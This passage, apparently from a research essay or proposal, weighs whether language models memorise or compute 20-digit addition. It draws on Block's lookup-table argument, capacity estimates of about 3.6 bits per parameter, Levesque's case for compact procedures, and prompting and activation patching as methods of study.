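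Block imagines programmers listing every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side always replies sensibly. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and prints the next line. After each further sentence from the judge, it does the same with everything typed so far. The machine would reply sensibly to anything, yet Block writes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

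Some philosophers reject this conclusion. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, argues that a system whose inputs and outputs match those of a human brain has the same mental properties, whatever happens in between. *Behaviorism and psychologism* accepts that the machine is unintelligent but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal process. These disagreements are about what counts as a mind. Whether a model looks up a sum or calculates it is a separate question, and Block's example shows that a finite list of correct answers cannot prove which it does.

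Block considers the objection that his machine could not be built, because an hour's conversation could go about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his argument needs only a logically possible machine, because his opponents were making a claim about the concept of intelligence. That is a good answer to them, but physical limits do apply to a language model, because it has to fit on real computers.

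Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a conversation a physical table of memorised replies could cover. Speech carries roughly 17 bits a second, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible conversations. A table the size of the universe, with one bit in every cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, would cover less than 37 seconds of conversation. Making the universe ten times wider would add only 0.6 seconds.

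### Twenty-digit sums

The same reasoning applies to addition. There are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers, and each sum takes about 67 bits, so a complete table would need about 7 × 10⁴¹ bits.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated how much a model can store. They trained small transformers on random strings, which contain no patterns, so a network can predict them only by memorising them. The amount stored is

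bits stored = length of the data in bits − (−log₂ P(data | model))

For example, if a model gives a random 1,000-bit string a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, it has stored 900 bits of it. As the researchers added data, the total amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could store about 54 billion of the sums, even if it stored nothing else. The chance that a randomly chosen pair is among them is about 5 in 10³⁰. So if a model correctly adds even one random pair of 20-digit numbers without a calculator, it almost certainly did not recall the answer.

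The estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter is uncertain. The models behind it had at most 6.9 million parameters, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter from a similar experiment. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits, based partly on an earlier study of invented facts. But the conclusion hardly depends on the exact figure. A 16-bit parameter cannot hold more than 16 bits, and even that much would raise the total only to about 240 billion sums. A model also cannot memorise sums it never saw. Morris and colleagues mention a model trained on 15 trillion tokens. Even if every token had been a complete sum, the training data would have covered only about one pair in 10²⁷.

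In the study with three-digit numbers, limited capacity can't rule out memorisation, because there are only 810,000 pairs and a complete table for one rule would fit in fewer than 3 million parameters. The study therefore has to rely on sums that the researchers know were absent from the training data.

#### Why a procedure would still fit

A stored procedure takes up far less space than a table of answers. Each of the 200 column steps produces one digit and a carry of 0 or 1, or about 4.3 bits. At Morris's rate, all 200 would fit in about 240 parameters, not counting the network that uses them. These steps are enough to add numbers of any length, so success with 20-digit numbers fits learned steps and a more general structure equally well.

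In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, Levesque would count the learned steps as real addition. He imagines a person who cannot add but has a book for adding twenty 10-digit numbers. A book that listed every answer would need 10²⁰⁰ entries. A short pamphlet could do the same job with a table for adding single digits and four procedures for combining the results. Levesque argues that someone who memorised the pamphlet would have learned to add, even if they had never heard of addition.

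He also argues that once a table is too large to exist, the only alternative is to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and combine the results, which is what addition is. This is convincing for a procedure that always works and extends easily to longer lists, but less so for a language model that is right 95% of the time, because a collection of narrow rules could reach that accuracy without working for every sum. Block foresaw a similar possibility, that a machine meant only to match ordinary people might combine a fairly small store of conversations with a "bag of tricks".

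*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes a broader version of Levesque's argument. The philosopher John Searle devised the Chinese Room thought experiment to show that a program could pass the Turing test without understanding anything. Many critics replied that the thought experiment misleads people into imagining something like a giant lookup table, whereas a compact program that passed would need to represent abstract concepts and to reason. The paper calls this argument interesting but does not endorse its conclusion about minds. For addition, compactness shows only that a model has found some regularity in the sums. The 200 steps are also compact, but they would give the wrong answer as soon as the carry became 2.

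### Prompting as a science

Most of the proposed study consists of prompts. In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) argue that researchers undervalue this kind of work because they confuse it with prompt engineering. Holtzman and Tan use the term "prompt science" for varying prompts systematically to test a falsifiable claim, such as that "let's think step by step" improves accuracy in maths.

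The strongest evidence for prompting is its record. Researchers discovered few-shot learning, the benefit of written reasoning and the reversal curse by giving models text and examining the replies. Prompting also works on models of any size and on models whose weights are secret. It can reveal specific weaknesses too. For example, GPT-4 could decode text in a shift cipher but had trouble encoding it, although both tasks use the same rule.

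Holtzman and Tan see sensitivity to wording as useful to scientists, though a nuisance to users. A model often has little context, so it treats small details of a prompt as clues to what the writer wants. Researchers can change those details one at a time and learn which ones the model uses. On this view, searching for a good prompt, which Chollet took as evidence against understanding, provides data about how a model interprets requests.

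But they also make a claim much like Chollet's. They write that difficulty in describing a task precisely in a prompt is a "powerful signal" that the model lacks an accurate representation of the concepts involved. This fits poorly with their own explanation of sensitivity, since a model can misread a clue about a task it represents well. Yang and colleagues also made some failed prompts succeed by strengthening the signal for the task inside the model. Difficulty in prompting is therefore a reason to investigate further, but only weak evidence about what a model represents.

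Holtzman and Tan compare prompting with research on models' internals using three levels of explanation from the neuroscientist David Marr: what a system does and why, what procedure it uses, and how its physical parts carry out that procedure. They think prompting works best at the first level, studying internals works best at the third, and the two methods overlap at the second. The dispute over whether models use learned steps or a general structure is about the procedure, so it belongs to the second level, where both methods can be used.

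Prompting can narrow down the possible procedures without examining the network's internals. If a model keeps answering 483 when the rule requires 493, it is probably using the old carry. But different procedures can give identical answers, and asking the model which one it used may not help, since Claude incorrectly described how it did addition.

Holtzman and Tan point out that looking inside a model is hard when the model is large, and usually requires a precise hypothesis about what to look for. They also think it has so far mostly confirmed what researchers already suspected. Claude's method of adding is a partial exception, since few people would have guessed it. The need for a hypothesis is less of a problem in the proposed study because the prompts supply one. The errors show which sums and which rule to examine, and patching then tests whether a carry inside the model causes those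 errors.

The patching results would apply directly only to the open model. Researchers could give a closed model the same prompts, using ordinary addition as the familiar rule, and check whether it makes the same mistakes. If it did, it would be more likely that the closed model uses a similar procedure, but confirming this would require access to its network.
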